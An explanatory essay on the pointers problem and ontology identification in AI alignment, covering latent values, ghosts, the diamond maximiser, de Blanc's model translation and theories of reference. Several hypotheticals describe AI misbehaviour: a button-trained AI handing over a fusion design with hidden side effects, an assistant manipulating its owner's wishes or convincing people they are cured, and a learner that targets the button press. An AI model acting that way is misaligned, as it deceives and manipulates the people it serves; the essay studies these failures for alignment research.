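People can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about. Wentworth compares this to how programmers store an infinite list in finite memory, by writing a rule that generates the entries and computing only the ones they need. If a person's utility is a sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, with one term for each human, and a decision affects only the third term, the person can decide by considering f(X₃) alone.

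This makes a person's behaviour a poor guide to what they value. Let F be 1 if the owner has figs, and H be 1 if a certain farmer abroad is doing well. Nothing the owner does affects the farmer, so H adds the same amount to all her options, and she will shop the same way whether her utility is F + H or just F.

An assistant might affect the farmer, though. Suppose one supplier delivers figs with probability 0.95 but ruins the farmer, while another delivers with probability 0.90 and does him no harm. An assistant that has learned F from the owner's shopping picks the first supplier. Under F + H, the first supplier scores 0.95 and the second 1.90.

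Some readers thought behaviour reveals more than this, and one suggested looking at people's votes and donations. Wentworth replied that a choice carries too little information. If you could give a dollar to any one of many people and chose the third, we would learn that you ranked that person highest but not how you valued the others. Another reader argued that people in rich countries give so little to the poor that they must care more about their self-image than about strangers. Giving so little may show that they care only a little about each stranger, but a small weight on each of a million people could still decide what a powerful assistant ought to do.

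### The dilemma of the two models

An assistant that wants to help has to plan with some model of the world, and Wentworth argues that neither of the obvious choices is satisfactory:

1. What a person wants depends on latent variables in that person's model.
2. The person wants those variables actually to have certain values, whatever anyone estimates.
3. The assistant needs a model to predict what its actions will bring about.
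4. If it uses the person's model, it will make the person's mistakes.
5. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to the person's variables.
6. So the assistant will either plan badly or, in some cases, have no well-defined goal to plan for.

A robot that planned with its owner's model of food would bring her dried figs for her cough and see no need for a doctor, even if she had pneumonia. A robot with a medical model would call the doctor, but it couldn't determine whether a fig was warming.

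Jacob Steinhardt had already warned that an AI's estimate of human values could go badly wrong if the AI's own model was mistaken. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse than this, because the mistakes may be in the human's model, and designers don't get to choose that. (He makes an exception for an AI that purely imitates people, which would have other problems, mostly because of people's own shortcomings.)

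The fifth premise holds only in some cases. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a suitable better model determines the person's variable if that variable is a natural latent. The fourth premise is also open to challenge, because an assistant could start from the person's way of learning without copying all of their present beliefs.

### Ghosts

Suppose that someone wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to seem happy. What should the assistant do if there are no ghosts?

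Several readers saw no difficulty. One said they would want ghosts to be happy if there were any, and that this wish requires nothing of anyone if ghosts don't exist. Another thought the assistant might waste some effort on ghosts, but no more than people already do.

Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), makes the case harder. Imagine that you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and that this is how you justify honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. Demski lists three ways you might respond, and the discussion of Wentworth's post supplies two more. Each suggests a different account of what you wanted in the first place:

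| Response | What it suggests about the original goal |
|---|---|
| Still wish ghosts well if there are any, but do nothing about it | The goal was conditional on there being ghosts |
| Drop every value that ghosts justified, and keep pleasure, beauty and dancing | The ghosts' happiness was the end, and honesty was a means to it |
| Stay honest and diligent without the explanation | The values never really depended on the ghosts |
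| Keep what you would have come to value anyway, and drop the rest | Some of the values were independent, and the belief in ghosts had distorted others |
| Go on pleasing your ancestors in a more abstract sense, perhaps by honouring their wishes | The goal concerned the ancestors, and you were wrong to think that they were still around |

The assistant can't easily tell from your behaviour which account is right. As a commenter on Demski's post points out, someone who lights incense may do it for the ghosts, out of cultural conformity, or because they like incense.

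The assistant might instead predict how you would respond to the news and act on that. Demski agrees this would be enough in ordinary cases. But if your whole morality rested on ghosts, you might not trust your first reaction, and you might want to think carefully, with help, before anyone treated it as your real values. The assistant could then predict that reaction perfectly and still not know whether to act on it.

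Another commenter doubts that many people are in this position, because most of a person's values don't depend on any single variable. This is probably true of ghosts, and most people who stopped believing in them would still protect their families. The argument is less reassuring for concepts that appear in nearly all of our values, such as "person" and "happy", if new discoveries ever cast doubt on them.

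### Several problems with one name

Demski found that people who discussed the pointers problem often had different problems in mind, and separated five of them:

| Problem | What makes it hard | An example with figs |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't examine an outcome thoroughly enough to judge it | The owner approves a year's shopping plan without checking every supplier |
| Compressed pointers | Designers can give the system only a little information, from which it has to learn the rest | "Get what the owner likes" is short, but a full account of her tastes is not |
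| Identifiability | Many combinations of beliefs and values fit the same behaviour | The owner buys plastic figs, either because she likes them or because she thinks they are real |
| Ontology mismatch | The person's values use concepts that the AI lacks | The owner wants warming figs |
| Wireheading and manipulation | The AI may find it easier to change what people want than to provide it | The robot talks the owner into wanting the dates she already has |

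These problems all matter because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of an approximate measure of what people want to stop being a good guide once somebody optimises it hard. Demski thinks Wentworth's post is mainly about ontology mismatch, with some of the first problem mixed in. The unreported killing is hard because the person can't see enough, and the ghosts are hard because the person's model contains something that doesn't exist in the world.

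Solving one problem may not solve the others. For example, an assistant that understood the owner's concepts perfectly could still gain by changing her wishes. Demski considers having it serve only her current wishes, which would remove its incentive to change her later ones. The assistant's goal would then change exactly when hers did.

Demski's example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes a person's various symptoms. Many psychologists believe that there is no such condition, only a set of symptoms that strongly reinforce one another. With five symptoms, a model with a hidden condition needs only five links, one to each symptom, while a model without one may need as many as ten, one for each pair of symptoms. A hidden variable can therefore be a useful shortcut even if nothing in the brain matches it. People adopt this shortcut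 and then want the condition cured.

Suppose an AI models all ten links and has no variable for depression. Its detailed model should make it better at helping, so going back to the simpler one would be a mistake. Aiming to convince people that they were cured would be worse. Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as if they were languages. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise this instead of settling for the best one available.

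Demski would rather start with what the person would accept as a better estimate. You can believe that a psychiatrist with an outstanding record understands depression better than you do, and so trust their judgement of how depressed someone is over your own. The AI should likewise use a model whose estimates track the truth *according to the person's beliefs*. It shouldn't aim to match the person's own estimates, because it could do that by fooling them.

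This proposal works even if nothing in the world corresponds to the variable, because the person supplies the standard. But it makes the AI depend on the person's judgement about whom to trust. The owner with the cough might trust no doctor as much as a healer who shares her theory of food. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective, because if a hidden variable doesn't objectively exist, only the people who use it can say what a better estimate would be.

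### Kosoy's solution

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy calls the question important but not very novel, since Peter de Blanc had described a similar one for a single agent whose picture of the world changes. Kosoy's main criticism is that the post treats the person's model as fixed. People learn, so it is better to think of their model as a prior, the beliefs they hold before seeing the evidence.

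This weakens the fourth premise of the dilemma. An assistant that starts with the owner's prior and adds everything it has observed doesn't have to keep her mistakes. If she would give up her theory of food after seeing enough medical trials, an assistant that has seen those trials can give it up too. Demski had made a related argument for using the person's prior, because a plan based on beliefs the person doesn't trust can seem reckless to them even if its goal is perfect.

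The utility function then has to make sense under every hypothesis in the prior. Kosoy starts with a coarse "ontological model", which has a set of states S_ont and a reward *r* for each. Every hypothesis in the prior is a more detailed model with its own set of states S. It comes with an interpretation map ι that assigns each detailed state to a coarse one. The reward for a detailed state *s* is

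*r*(ι(*s*)).

Suppose the coarse model has two states, "figs" with reward 1 and "no figs" with reward 0. One hypothesis might have separate states for fresh figs, dried figs and an empty bowl, and its map would send the first two to "figs" and the third to "no figs". Another might describe the contents of the bowl cell by cell, and its map would send each arrangement of cells to one of the same two states. The agent can move from one hypothesis to the other as evidence comes in, and its goal will still apply.

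The maps also have to be consistent with change over time. If we predict tomorrow's state with a detailed hypothesis and then translate it, the result has to be one that the coarse model permits. The coarse model therefore can't be too specific. If it assigned a probability of exactly 0.7 to figs surviving the night, every hypothesis would have to assign the same probability, and the agent could never learn a different one. Kosoy avoids this by giving the coarse model a set of permitted probabilities at each step.

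We can infer the owner's prior and utility function from her behaviour only if she acts nearly optimally according to them. It is then unclear how an assistant given the same prior and goal could do better than she does. Kosoy answers that the assistant can observe and act in different ways from her. For example, it may have access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider a richer range of hypotheses.

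The proposal deals well with ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong belief about where figs grow. Mistakes in the coarse model itself are harder, because that model never changes. If its only states were "warming figs" and "cooling figs", every hypothesis would have to sort the fruit into those two classes. The model could represent a world without ghosts only if one of its states already allowed for it. Kosoy also leaves open what an agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations. One might map a photograph of figs in front of the camera to "figs" and the other to "no figs", and the agent couldn't tell from the camera image which was right.

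### Is it a type error to want values satisfied?

Wentworth makes the stronger claim that it is a "type error" to talk about one's values "actually being satisfied". In programming, a type error occurs when a function is given the wrong kind of input, such as a word where it needs a number. A person's utility function takes the variables of that person's model as inputs. The real kitchen isn't one of those variables, so on this view it makes no sense to ask what utility the kitchen has.

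But programmers can often fix a type error by converting the input. Suppose that a rule *c* takes a state *w* of the world and returns the values of the person's variables. Then u(*c*(*w*)) is well defined, and whether the person's goals are satisfied depends on the world. The theories of reference are attempts to specify *c* for different concepts. They differ on whether plastic figs count as figs, but on any sensible version an empty kitchen contains no figs.

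Ordinary concepts can also refer to things that people describe badly, as in Demski's example of the blindfolded person in Paris. Someone can be wrong about what tables are made of and still want another table. One commenter says that tables don't have to be "real in a reductionist sense" for someone to want one.

Even wishes about ghosts can have satisfaction conditions. If there are no ghosts, "There is a happy ghost in the attic" is false, so the wish for one goes unsatisfied, while "Every ghost is happy" is true in standard logic, so that wish is satisfied automatically. Neither wish involves a type error, but the person who had them may not think either result captures what mattered.

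*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) takes a softer position than the "type error" claim. It describes a computer-generated object that exists only in the images on a television. Because the images are consistent, viewers can discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will still be there later. People can likewise learn about Harry Potter, although the name refers to nothing in the real world. According to the post, human values are "fictional" in this sense. We learn about them through the reward signals in our brains, and they are real to the extent that we can predict those signals more easily by assuming that one consistent set of values produces them.

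If this is right, a person can be mistaken about their own values even though those values don't represent a physical thing. Whether the world provides what the person wants is a separate question. For example, a viewer could learn everything about the object on the television and still be unable to polish out the scratch.

It therefore seems too strong to say that goals in general involve a type error. The claim is more plausible where no rule *c* gives an answer, or where several reasonable rules give different answers. "Warming figs" might mean dried figs, figs that raise the body's temperature, or figs that help with a cough. A robot that knew everything about food could still need to ask the owner which she would accept. Wentworth needs only this weaker claim, since he goes on to ask what people's concepts refer to and allows that some of them do refer.

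### If the AI already has the concept

A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* objected that an advanced AI will understand English very well, so we could pick out the variable in its model that corresponds to one of ours by describing the thing in words. The commenter considers making the AI care about it a separate "motivation problem" that has nothing to do with ghosts. An alien could agree with you on exactly what human happiness is and still not care about it.

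Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often someone presses a button. You promise to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what you mean, but because it was trained to get the button pressed, it may still give you a design with side effects that you won't notice until you have pressed the button. Its designers needed to know which variable in the AI stood for what they meant, or to have some other way of pointing to it in the training signal.

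The commenter answered that what counts as a pointer would then depend on who was receiving it. One alien might obey any command it understood, another might learn from rewards, and others might need neurosurgery or thousands of years of selective breeding. A pointer sufficient for each alien would be more like a complete method for aligning it. Wentworth thinks that all four cases share a smaller problem. The command has to specify everything that matters, the rewards or the breeding have to favour the right thing, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. Getting an AI to follow a good specification is no longer part of the pointers problem.

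This is a good answer to the worry that the pointers problem covers everything, but the commenter's distinction is still useful because solving one part may not help with the other. Language models handle everyday requests well, which suggests that they have usable concepts of most everyday things. Another commenter warns that an AI may use the same word as people but mean something different by it. For example, its concept of a fusion generator might leave out the safety features that people take for granted. The models' success with everyday requests is weaker evidence about what their training has led them to pursue. The fig robot could still be pursuing whatever looked right on the camera above the bowl.

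## What a goal refers to when the picture of the world changes

Suppose the designers do find the robot's variable for figs and attach its goal to that variable. The robot later learns from a botany textbook that what people call a fig is a hollow, fleshy stem lined with tiny flowers, each of which can ripen into a separate fruit. If the designers wrote the goal as "at least six fruits of the fig tree in the bowl", a single fig now more than satisfies it.

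The owner still wants what she wanted yesterday, but the robot's goal is written in terms of its ontology, the basic objects and properties that make up its world model, and that ontology has changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function may have no clear meaning in the new model, and the agent can't plan until the function has one. The designer's side of the problem, called ontology identification, is how to give an agent a goal that will still work after its ontology changes in ways nobody foresaw.

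### The diamond maximiser

The standard test case is an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is convenient because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the difficulty of specifying the goal does not come from the vagueness of human values.

Suppose physicists build the agent around 1900, before anyone knows about atomic nuclei. Atoms are the basic objects in its model. Each atom has a record that gives a number for its element (6 for carbon), then lists the atoms it is bound to. An atom in a diamond has the record 6: (6, 6, 6, 6), and one in graphite has 6: (6, 6, 6). The utility function counts the diamond records.

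The agent then finds from experiments that atoms have parts. The basic objects in its new model are protons, neutrons and electrons. No record starts with a 6 any more, so the count is zero whatever the agent does, even if it fills a vault with diamonds.

Intuitively, the agent should now interpret "carbon atom" as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and a bond as a sharing of electrons. This reinterpretation is called utility rebinding, but the utility function contains no instruction to do it.

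### An agent that can believe only in atoms

The designers might try to prevent the crisis by allowing only hypotheses written in terms of atoms, so that the count always applies. Suppose a version of AIXI considers only universes made of classical atoms, and has a rule for working out what its webcam would show in each one. The real universe isn't among them, so when AIXI sees experimental results that depend on quantum physics, it has to find the simplest atomic universe that would produce them. That universe probably contains an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam.

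This hypothesis sounds silly, but the agent has no better one. It implies that everything the agent has ever seen, including every diamond, is part of the simulation. Those diamonds contain no basic carbon atoms, so they don't count toward the agent's goal. The agent cares only about diamonds outside the simulation, in the universe that contains the giant computer. It is hard to predict what the agent would do about them, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds here.

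Adding quantum universes to the list doesn't help unless the utility function changes too. Suppose the function can't find any carbon in a quantum universe and gives every such universe the same value, *c*. If *p* is the probability that the universe is atomic, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = *p* × E[U | *a*, atomic] + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If the agent can't change which kind of universe it lives in, the last term is the same for every action. Then for any nonzero *p*, however small, the ranking of actions depends only on what they achieve in atomic universes.

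For example, suppose *p* is one in a million, so the agent is almost certain that the universe is quantum, and *c* is 0. Plan X would make 1,000 tonnes of diamond in a quantum universe and 2 tonnes in an atomic one. Plan Y would make none in a quantum universe and 3 tonnes in an atomic one. Plan X scores 0.000002 and plan Y scores 0.000003, so the agent picks Y. An agent can therefore have an excellent understanding of physics and still base its choice entirely on a possibility it considers almost certainly false. An agent that gives quantum universes zero probability compares 2 with 3 and also picks Y. Nobody could tell from the two agents' behaviour which one disbelieves in quantum universes and which one doesn't care about them.

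A real agent would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics. For example, it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and designers who had located "carbon" in the old representation would have to locate it again in the new one.

### De Blanc's translation between models

In Kosoy's answer to the pointers problem, every hypothesis comes with a map from its detailed states to the coarse states over which the goal is defined. De Blanc offers a procedure for finding such a map.

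The procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix T*ˣ* gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have the same actions and observations, since the agent's body hasn't changed. The aim is to find two translations, φ, which turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and ψ, which turns each old state into a distribution over new ones.

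1. Fill φ and ψ with random probabilities.
2. For each action, predict its result in the new model directly, using T₁*ˣ*. Then predict it by a detour: translate the state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back, which gives ψT₀*ˣ*φ. Make the same comparison for the old model, between T₀*ˣ* and φT₁*ˣ*ψ.
3. Compare predicted observations as well, A₁ with A₀φ and A₀ with A₁ψ.
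4. Add up the mismatches. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the approximate one gives less probability to what actually happens.
5. Keep making small changes to φ and ψ that lower the total, until no small change helps. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best result.
6. Give each new state *s* the utility U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × U₀(*t*), where the sum runs over the old states *t*.

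De Blanc tested this on a corridor, which we can treat as an aisle in the fig robot's store. The robot believes that the aisle has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five places. The table shows the best translation from ten runs and two goals carried over with it. De Blanc's goal was to stand at the right end. In the other goal, which is invented for this example, the second of the original four places has figs and is worth 1, and the third has a wet floor and is worth −1.

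| New place | Translation into the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility with figs at old place 2 and a wet floor at old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Place 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Place 2 (0.503) or place 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | Place 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | Place 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation is imperfect because four places can't fully match five. In the new model, a step to the right from the third place always leads to the fourth, but translating through the old model gives the fourth place a probability of only 0.36. This adds ln(1/0.36), or about 1.02, to the total mismatch. Still, the method carries over de Blanc's goal as most people would want, and the robot goes to the right end.

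With the other goal, the middle place's utility is arbitrary. This translation gives it a utility of 0.503 − 0.496 = 0.007, so the robot slightly prefers it to either end of the aisle. But because the aisle is symmetric, the mirror image of this translation has exactly the same total mismatch, and it gives the middle place a utility of −0.007. Whether the robot seeks out the middle place or avoids it depends on the random numbers that the search started from.

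A more serious problem comes from de Blanc's requirement that the translation depend only on the structure of the models and not on how anyone labels the states. Suppose the old model has one state for a shut box of figs and another for a shut box of stones, and the robot has no way to open or weigh a box. A translation that swaps the two states fits just as well as one that doesn't, and it would give the stones the value of the figs. The English and German vectors had the same problem when every distance between them was 3.

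De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hopes it will start a discussion. One suggestion is to study how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Scientists have changed their picture of the world many times, and philosophers have argued at length about what happened to the meanings of scientific terms as a result.

### What Newton's "mass" referred to

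Newton's physics has one quantity called mass, but relativity has two that the word could refer to. Rest mass stays the same however fast an object moves, while relativistic mass grows with speed. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, an object with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. The two are almost equal at the speeds Newton dealt with, so his use of the word fits both almost equally well.

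Hartry Field discussed this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), he concluded that the Newtonians' word "mass" partially referred to both quantities but did not determinately refer to either.

In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field makes the same point about the phrase "heavier than" before Newton, when people didn't distinguish mass from weight. If the phrase stood for nothing, nobody back then was ever right to call one thing heavier than another, which is hard to accept. Field instead looks at whether mass and weight agree. If one stone has both more mass and more weight than another, it is heavier in the old sense. But if a rock on the moon has more mass and less weight than a rock on earth, there is no fact about which is heavier in the old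 sense. Field adds that our own terms may be indeterminate in ways that only future physicists will notice.

Some physicists would object to the example. Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, holds that modern relativity has only one mass, the Newtonian mass, which doesn't vary with velocity. This may be the best way for physicists to talk now, but it doesn't show that Newton's own usage had already determined what "mass" referred to.

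Partial reference also makes sense for goals. Suppose that Newtonians built an agent to make a space probe as massive as possible. The agent could build a 1.1 kg probe and leave it parked, or a 1 kg probe and accelerate it to 60 per cent of the speed of light. The parked probe has more rest mass, but the fast one has more relativistic mass (1.25 kg against 1.1 kg), so the better choice depends on which kind of mass the goal refers to. A parked probe of 1.3 kg would beat the fast one on either reading. The old goal therefore still settles many choices, and the agent needs new guidance only where the readings disagree.

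### Phlogiston, caloric and electricity

Other words seem to have lost their referents altogether. Chemists once explained burning by saying that a substance called phlogiston escapes from whatever burns, but there is no such substance. If a goal about phlogiston can turn out to refer to nothing, perhaps a goal about carbon can too.

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend arrived at a very general version of this worry (Sankey 2000, *The language of science*). They held that a scientific term gets its meaning from the whole theory around it, so a new theory may refer to different things even when it keeps the old words. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if each term's reference depends on the whole theory, an error in the theory could leave all its terms referring to nothing. An agent whose goals worked like this could lose them all whenever it corrected a mistake.

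Causal theorists reply that reference can survive a change of theory, because later speakers inherit a word's referent from earlier speakers, whatever they believe about it. On this view, "carbon" referred to atoms with six protons before anyone had heard of protons. Sankey thinks the reply is promising but has two problems. If someone had defined "phlogiston" by pointing at a fire and saying "whatever causes that", the word would refer to oxygen. And if an explorer on Mars names a catlike animal by pointing at one, the pointing doesn't settle whether the name covers a species, a sex or every animal on the planet.

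According to Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, such objections mostly attack a caricature of the causal theory, because its leading proponents always allowed people to introduce a word by a description. "Phlogiston" can mean roughly "the substance emitted in combustion", and since nothing fits that description, the word refers to nothing. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues instead that some central terms of phlogiston theory can be regarded as referring.

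Even if the causal theorists are right about what "carbon" refers to, that doesn't solve the diamond maximiser's problem. Its symbol 6 may always have referred to atoms with six protons, but its utility function still searches the new model for records that start with a 6, and there aren't any.

*Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) helps explain why some words still refer to something after a discovery and others don't. Some assumptions clearly belong to a word's definition, some clearly don't, and for others nothing settles the matter. This vagueness is harmless as long as exactly one thing fits the assumptions that clearly belong, and that thing also fits the unsettled ones. For example, "atom" might mean the smallest part of matter that chemists can separate, of a different kind for each element, which combines with others in simple whole-number ratios. The discovery of the nucleus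 leaves all of that true. But the diamond maximiser's count in effect treated something as carbon only if it had no parts. A definition with fewer requirements might have survived the discovery, though one with too few can fit more than one thing, as Newton's definition of mass fits both kinds of mass.

When a doubtful assumption about something turns out to be false, Papineau finds no principle that decides whether we should still say the thing exists. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid, which they called caloric, and that electricity was a fluid too. Both ideas were wrong in much the same way, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau suspects that the difference had more to do with whether the scientists responsible wanted to continue a tradition or break with it.

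When a theory is replaced, scientists may conclude that something it described doesn't exist, as they did with caloric, or keep the word and revise their account of the thing, as they did with electricity. The choice does little harm in science, because people can state the same facts either way. It matters much more in an agent's goal. If an agent that makes diamonds changes its theory of matter, it will give up on diamonds if it treats them like caloric, but go on making them if it treats them like electricity.

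### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The most direct fix is to rebind "carbon" to nuclei with six protons. This handles the discovery of the nucleus, but designers in 1900 could not have written that rule, and the agent might later discover that protons have parts. A more general fix would be a program that searches each new model for the right kind of structure, such as clusters with six parts of one sort, each joined to four similar clusters. The agent could rerun the search whenever its ontology changes. But to write the program, the designers would need to know a good deal about how the agent's future models will represent things.

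Even after a successful search, the agent has to make distinctions that the old goal didn't need. A carbon-14 nucleus has six protons, like all carbon, but eight neutrons instead of the usual six. It forms the same bonds, so one could make a diamond out of it. The diamond would be heavier than usual, and in about 5,700 years half of its carbon would have turned into nitrogen. A rule based on protons would count it as a diamond and a rule based on weight would not. The old utility function doesn't determine which rule to use, because it didn't distinguish the two kinds of carbon. A jeweller would probably be happy with the diamond, but somebody who wanted it to last a million years would not.

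The same thing can happen with concepts that matter more. Someone who has met only people and objects like rocks has no trouble applying the word "person". Then they learn about chimpanzees, which can plan and may feel empathy but have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and no language with a recursive grammar. We could know everything about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about whether chimpanzees are persons, in the sense of beings we should care about as we care about each other. If we redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition would include or exclude chimpanzees whether or not we had thought about them. It might also change cases that had seemed settled, for example by excluding babies if it required grammar.

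In some varieties of fig, a wasp crawls into the fig to pollinate it and dies there. If the owner has asked for vegetarian food and the robot learns about the wasps, it can't work out from botany whether she would still accept figs.

Perhaps we can separate the technical part of rebinding from these decisions. The agent could use a formula to carry over the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon, and leave the doubtful ones for people to decide.

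### Causal models, and asking the programmers

AIXI's hypotheses could be any programs, which made it impossible to look inside them for diamonds. The atoms-only agent's hypotheses were instead so restricted that they left out the real universe. A compromise is to restrict the form of the hypotheses but not their subject matter, for example by requiring each one to be a causal model. The designers could then define diamonds as the causes of certain pictures, and the definition would apply to any model that includes pictures, whether it describes the world in terms of atoms or quarks.

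This is an improvement, but the distance problem comes back, since a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the diamond, the light and the camera. A causal model could also predict well by simulating some other program, which would again hide the diamonds inside a computation. And if a very capable agent believes that distant superintelligences are simulating many copies of it, the most probable cause of its pictures may be whatever those superintelligences have chosen. The proposal would work best if the simplest accurate model already had a separate variable for diamond, as it might if diamond is a natural latent.

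The agent could also ask its programmers what to do. This is better than pursuing a weighted mixture of every possible reading of its goal, particularly when the readings lead to different plans. But the agent needs to know who its programmers are. If its goal defines them as things made of fundamental carbon atoms, it will find no programmers in a world of quantum fields, so it can't ask them what "programmer" should mean now.

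A definition such as "whatever caused this agent's code to exist" might work better when the agent's model changes, because it mentions no particular physics. It would still need to be made more precise, since the programmers' parents also helped cause the code to exist. The programmers also have to understand the question. They can say whether carbon-14 counts as carbon once somebody has explained neutrons to them, but an agent with a very unfamiliar model might have trouble explaining what the choice was.

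### Can a machine do the rebinding by itself?

Alex Flint and co-authors doubt that anyone could automate the process and also guarantee that it was safe. They imagine a network, the predictor, that has learned to forecast sensor data from a vault with a diamond in it. People have labelled a limited set of easy cases according to whether the diamond is still in the vault. An "automated ontology identifier" uses these labels to find a reporter, a simple function that reads the answer from the predictor's internal workings. The reporter must meet two conditions:

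- It never answers yes when the true answer is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes.
- It answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

The conditions look modest, but applying them repeatedly leads a long way. Any new yes has to be correct, so the designers can add that case to the labelled ones and start again. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in which the diamond really is in the vault, and people can recognise 100 of them. Each round adds at least one, so after 900 rounds at most the system recognises them all. (This assumes that the designers can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next round. Where there are infinitely many cases, Flint and co-authors don't show that the process reaches them all.)

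Such a system could apply the concept of a diamond in situations so unfamiliar that people would have to revise the concept. How they revised it would depend on what they wanted, as it did with carbon-14. But the labels covered only factual questions about easy cases, so it is unclear how the system could have learned anything about people's values. Flint and co-authors conclude that an automated identifier of this kind is impossible, though they acknowledge having no formal proof. Their conclusion doesn't rule out people studying a network piece by piece and working out for themselves where their concepts appear in it.

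Flint and co-authors argue that a system couldn't just stop when a case became too unfamiliar, because it would have to know our values to know when to stop. They imagine robotic surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because it can no longer digest any food on earth. Moving or turning a dog is also a simple geometric change, but it does no harm. A mirror-image diamond would be fine too. The dog's case is different because we care whether the dog can eat.

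One commenter replies that a reporter doesn't have to classify everything. It could answer "ambiguous" if, for instance, someone had taken the diamond apart and reassembled it. A planner that needed a clear yes would then avoid such situations. Another commenter thinks the argument shifts from questions that have objective answers to questions that depend on values. The larger the set of cases, the stronger the assumption that a useful predictor can always be found, so a strange conclusion may only show that the assumption was false. Someone else suggests that the process might stop by itself once it had covered whatever clearly follows from the labelled examples.

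These replies weaken the claim that an identifier must generalise either not at all or without limit.

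## Conveying a goal by examples, feedback and words

People teach each other concepts by pointing at things, correcting mistakes and talking, without looking inside anyone's head. The robot's owner could try the same at the market by holding up a fig and saying, "This is a fig. Bring me six."

### Pointing

The thing in her hand is a fig, a fruit, a purple object and something she is holding. She means to name it *as* a fig, and something has to make it true that she is naming it as a fig. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's classic statement of the problem. The explorer on Mars had the same difficulty in naming a catlike animal.

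Devitt and Sterelny concluded that the speaker also needs a description in mind, such as "this species of animal". The description has to be true and to exclude something, which "this thing" doesn't. But the words "species of animal" need a referent too, and if another description supplies it, the words in that description also need referents. Reinikainen adds that children learn "dog" before "animal", which would be odd if they needed the general word to fix what the particular one refers to. The owner can say "this *kind of fruit*", but that helps only if the robot already sorts fruit into kinds roughly as she does.

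Reinikainen's alternative relies on how the object's properties explain one another. A cat's ancestry and genes explain why it has whiskers and hunts. Its whiskers don't explain why it is a cat, and being a mammal explains much less about it. So "cat" attaches to the property that explains the features the speaker noticed. Likewise, being a fig explains the sweetness, the seeds and the thin skin, while being purple explains none of them. This works fairly well for figs, although the variety of the fig she is holding may explain its colour and flavour even better than its species does. Reinikainen defends the account only for natural kinds that people can observe, so the robot couldn't use it to work out what she means by "bowl" or "nice".

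Max Deutsch has proposed a quicker solution. When hot acid cracks a glass beaker, the heat is responsible, not the acidity. Likewise, an explorer names an elephant because it is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that a single event has many relevant causes. The beaker's shape and the thickness of its glass mattered too. The explorer wouldn't have named the elephant if it had been microscopic or on another continent, or if he hadn't seen it or hadn't wanted to name anything. We can explain the broken beaker by citing several causes, but a word has to refer to a single kind of thing. This reply seems right, and it also applies to the robot, since the fig, the light and the owner's intentions all help to cause what reaches its camera and microphone.

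### Whatever gets the label

More examples remove some of the ambiguity. If the owner also shows the robot a green fig, a plum and a purple sock, and says which are figs, she rules out "purple object". But she can't rule out "thing that the owner calls a fig", because every example she gives fits that too.

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates the difficulty with an AI that watches a pedestal through a webcam. One person puts objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. If the target is instead a fig in a bowl, the chain of causes runs from the farm to the fig, the fig in the bowl, the labeller's view of it, the labeller's belief that it is a fig, and the button press. The designers want the goal to refer to the fig in the bowl, but they use the button to indicate it.

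Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes. In 500 there is a fig in the bowl and the labeller presses the button. In 12 there is a convincing wax fig and the labeller presses the button by mistake. In 3 the labeller's hand slips, and in the other 485 there is no fig and no press.

| What the robot might take the labels to mark | Scenes it gets right |
|---|---|
| There is a fig in the bowl | 985 |
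| The labeller thinks there is a fig in the bowl | 997 |
| Someone presses the button | 1,000 |

The later a concept comes in the chain, the better it fits the labels, because it includes the effects of everything before it. In Arbital's example, a labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A theory of what presses the button can explain that label, but no theory of strawberries can.

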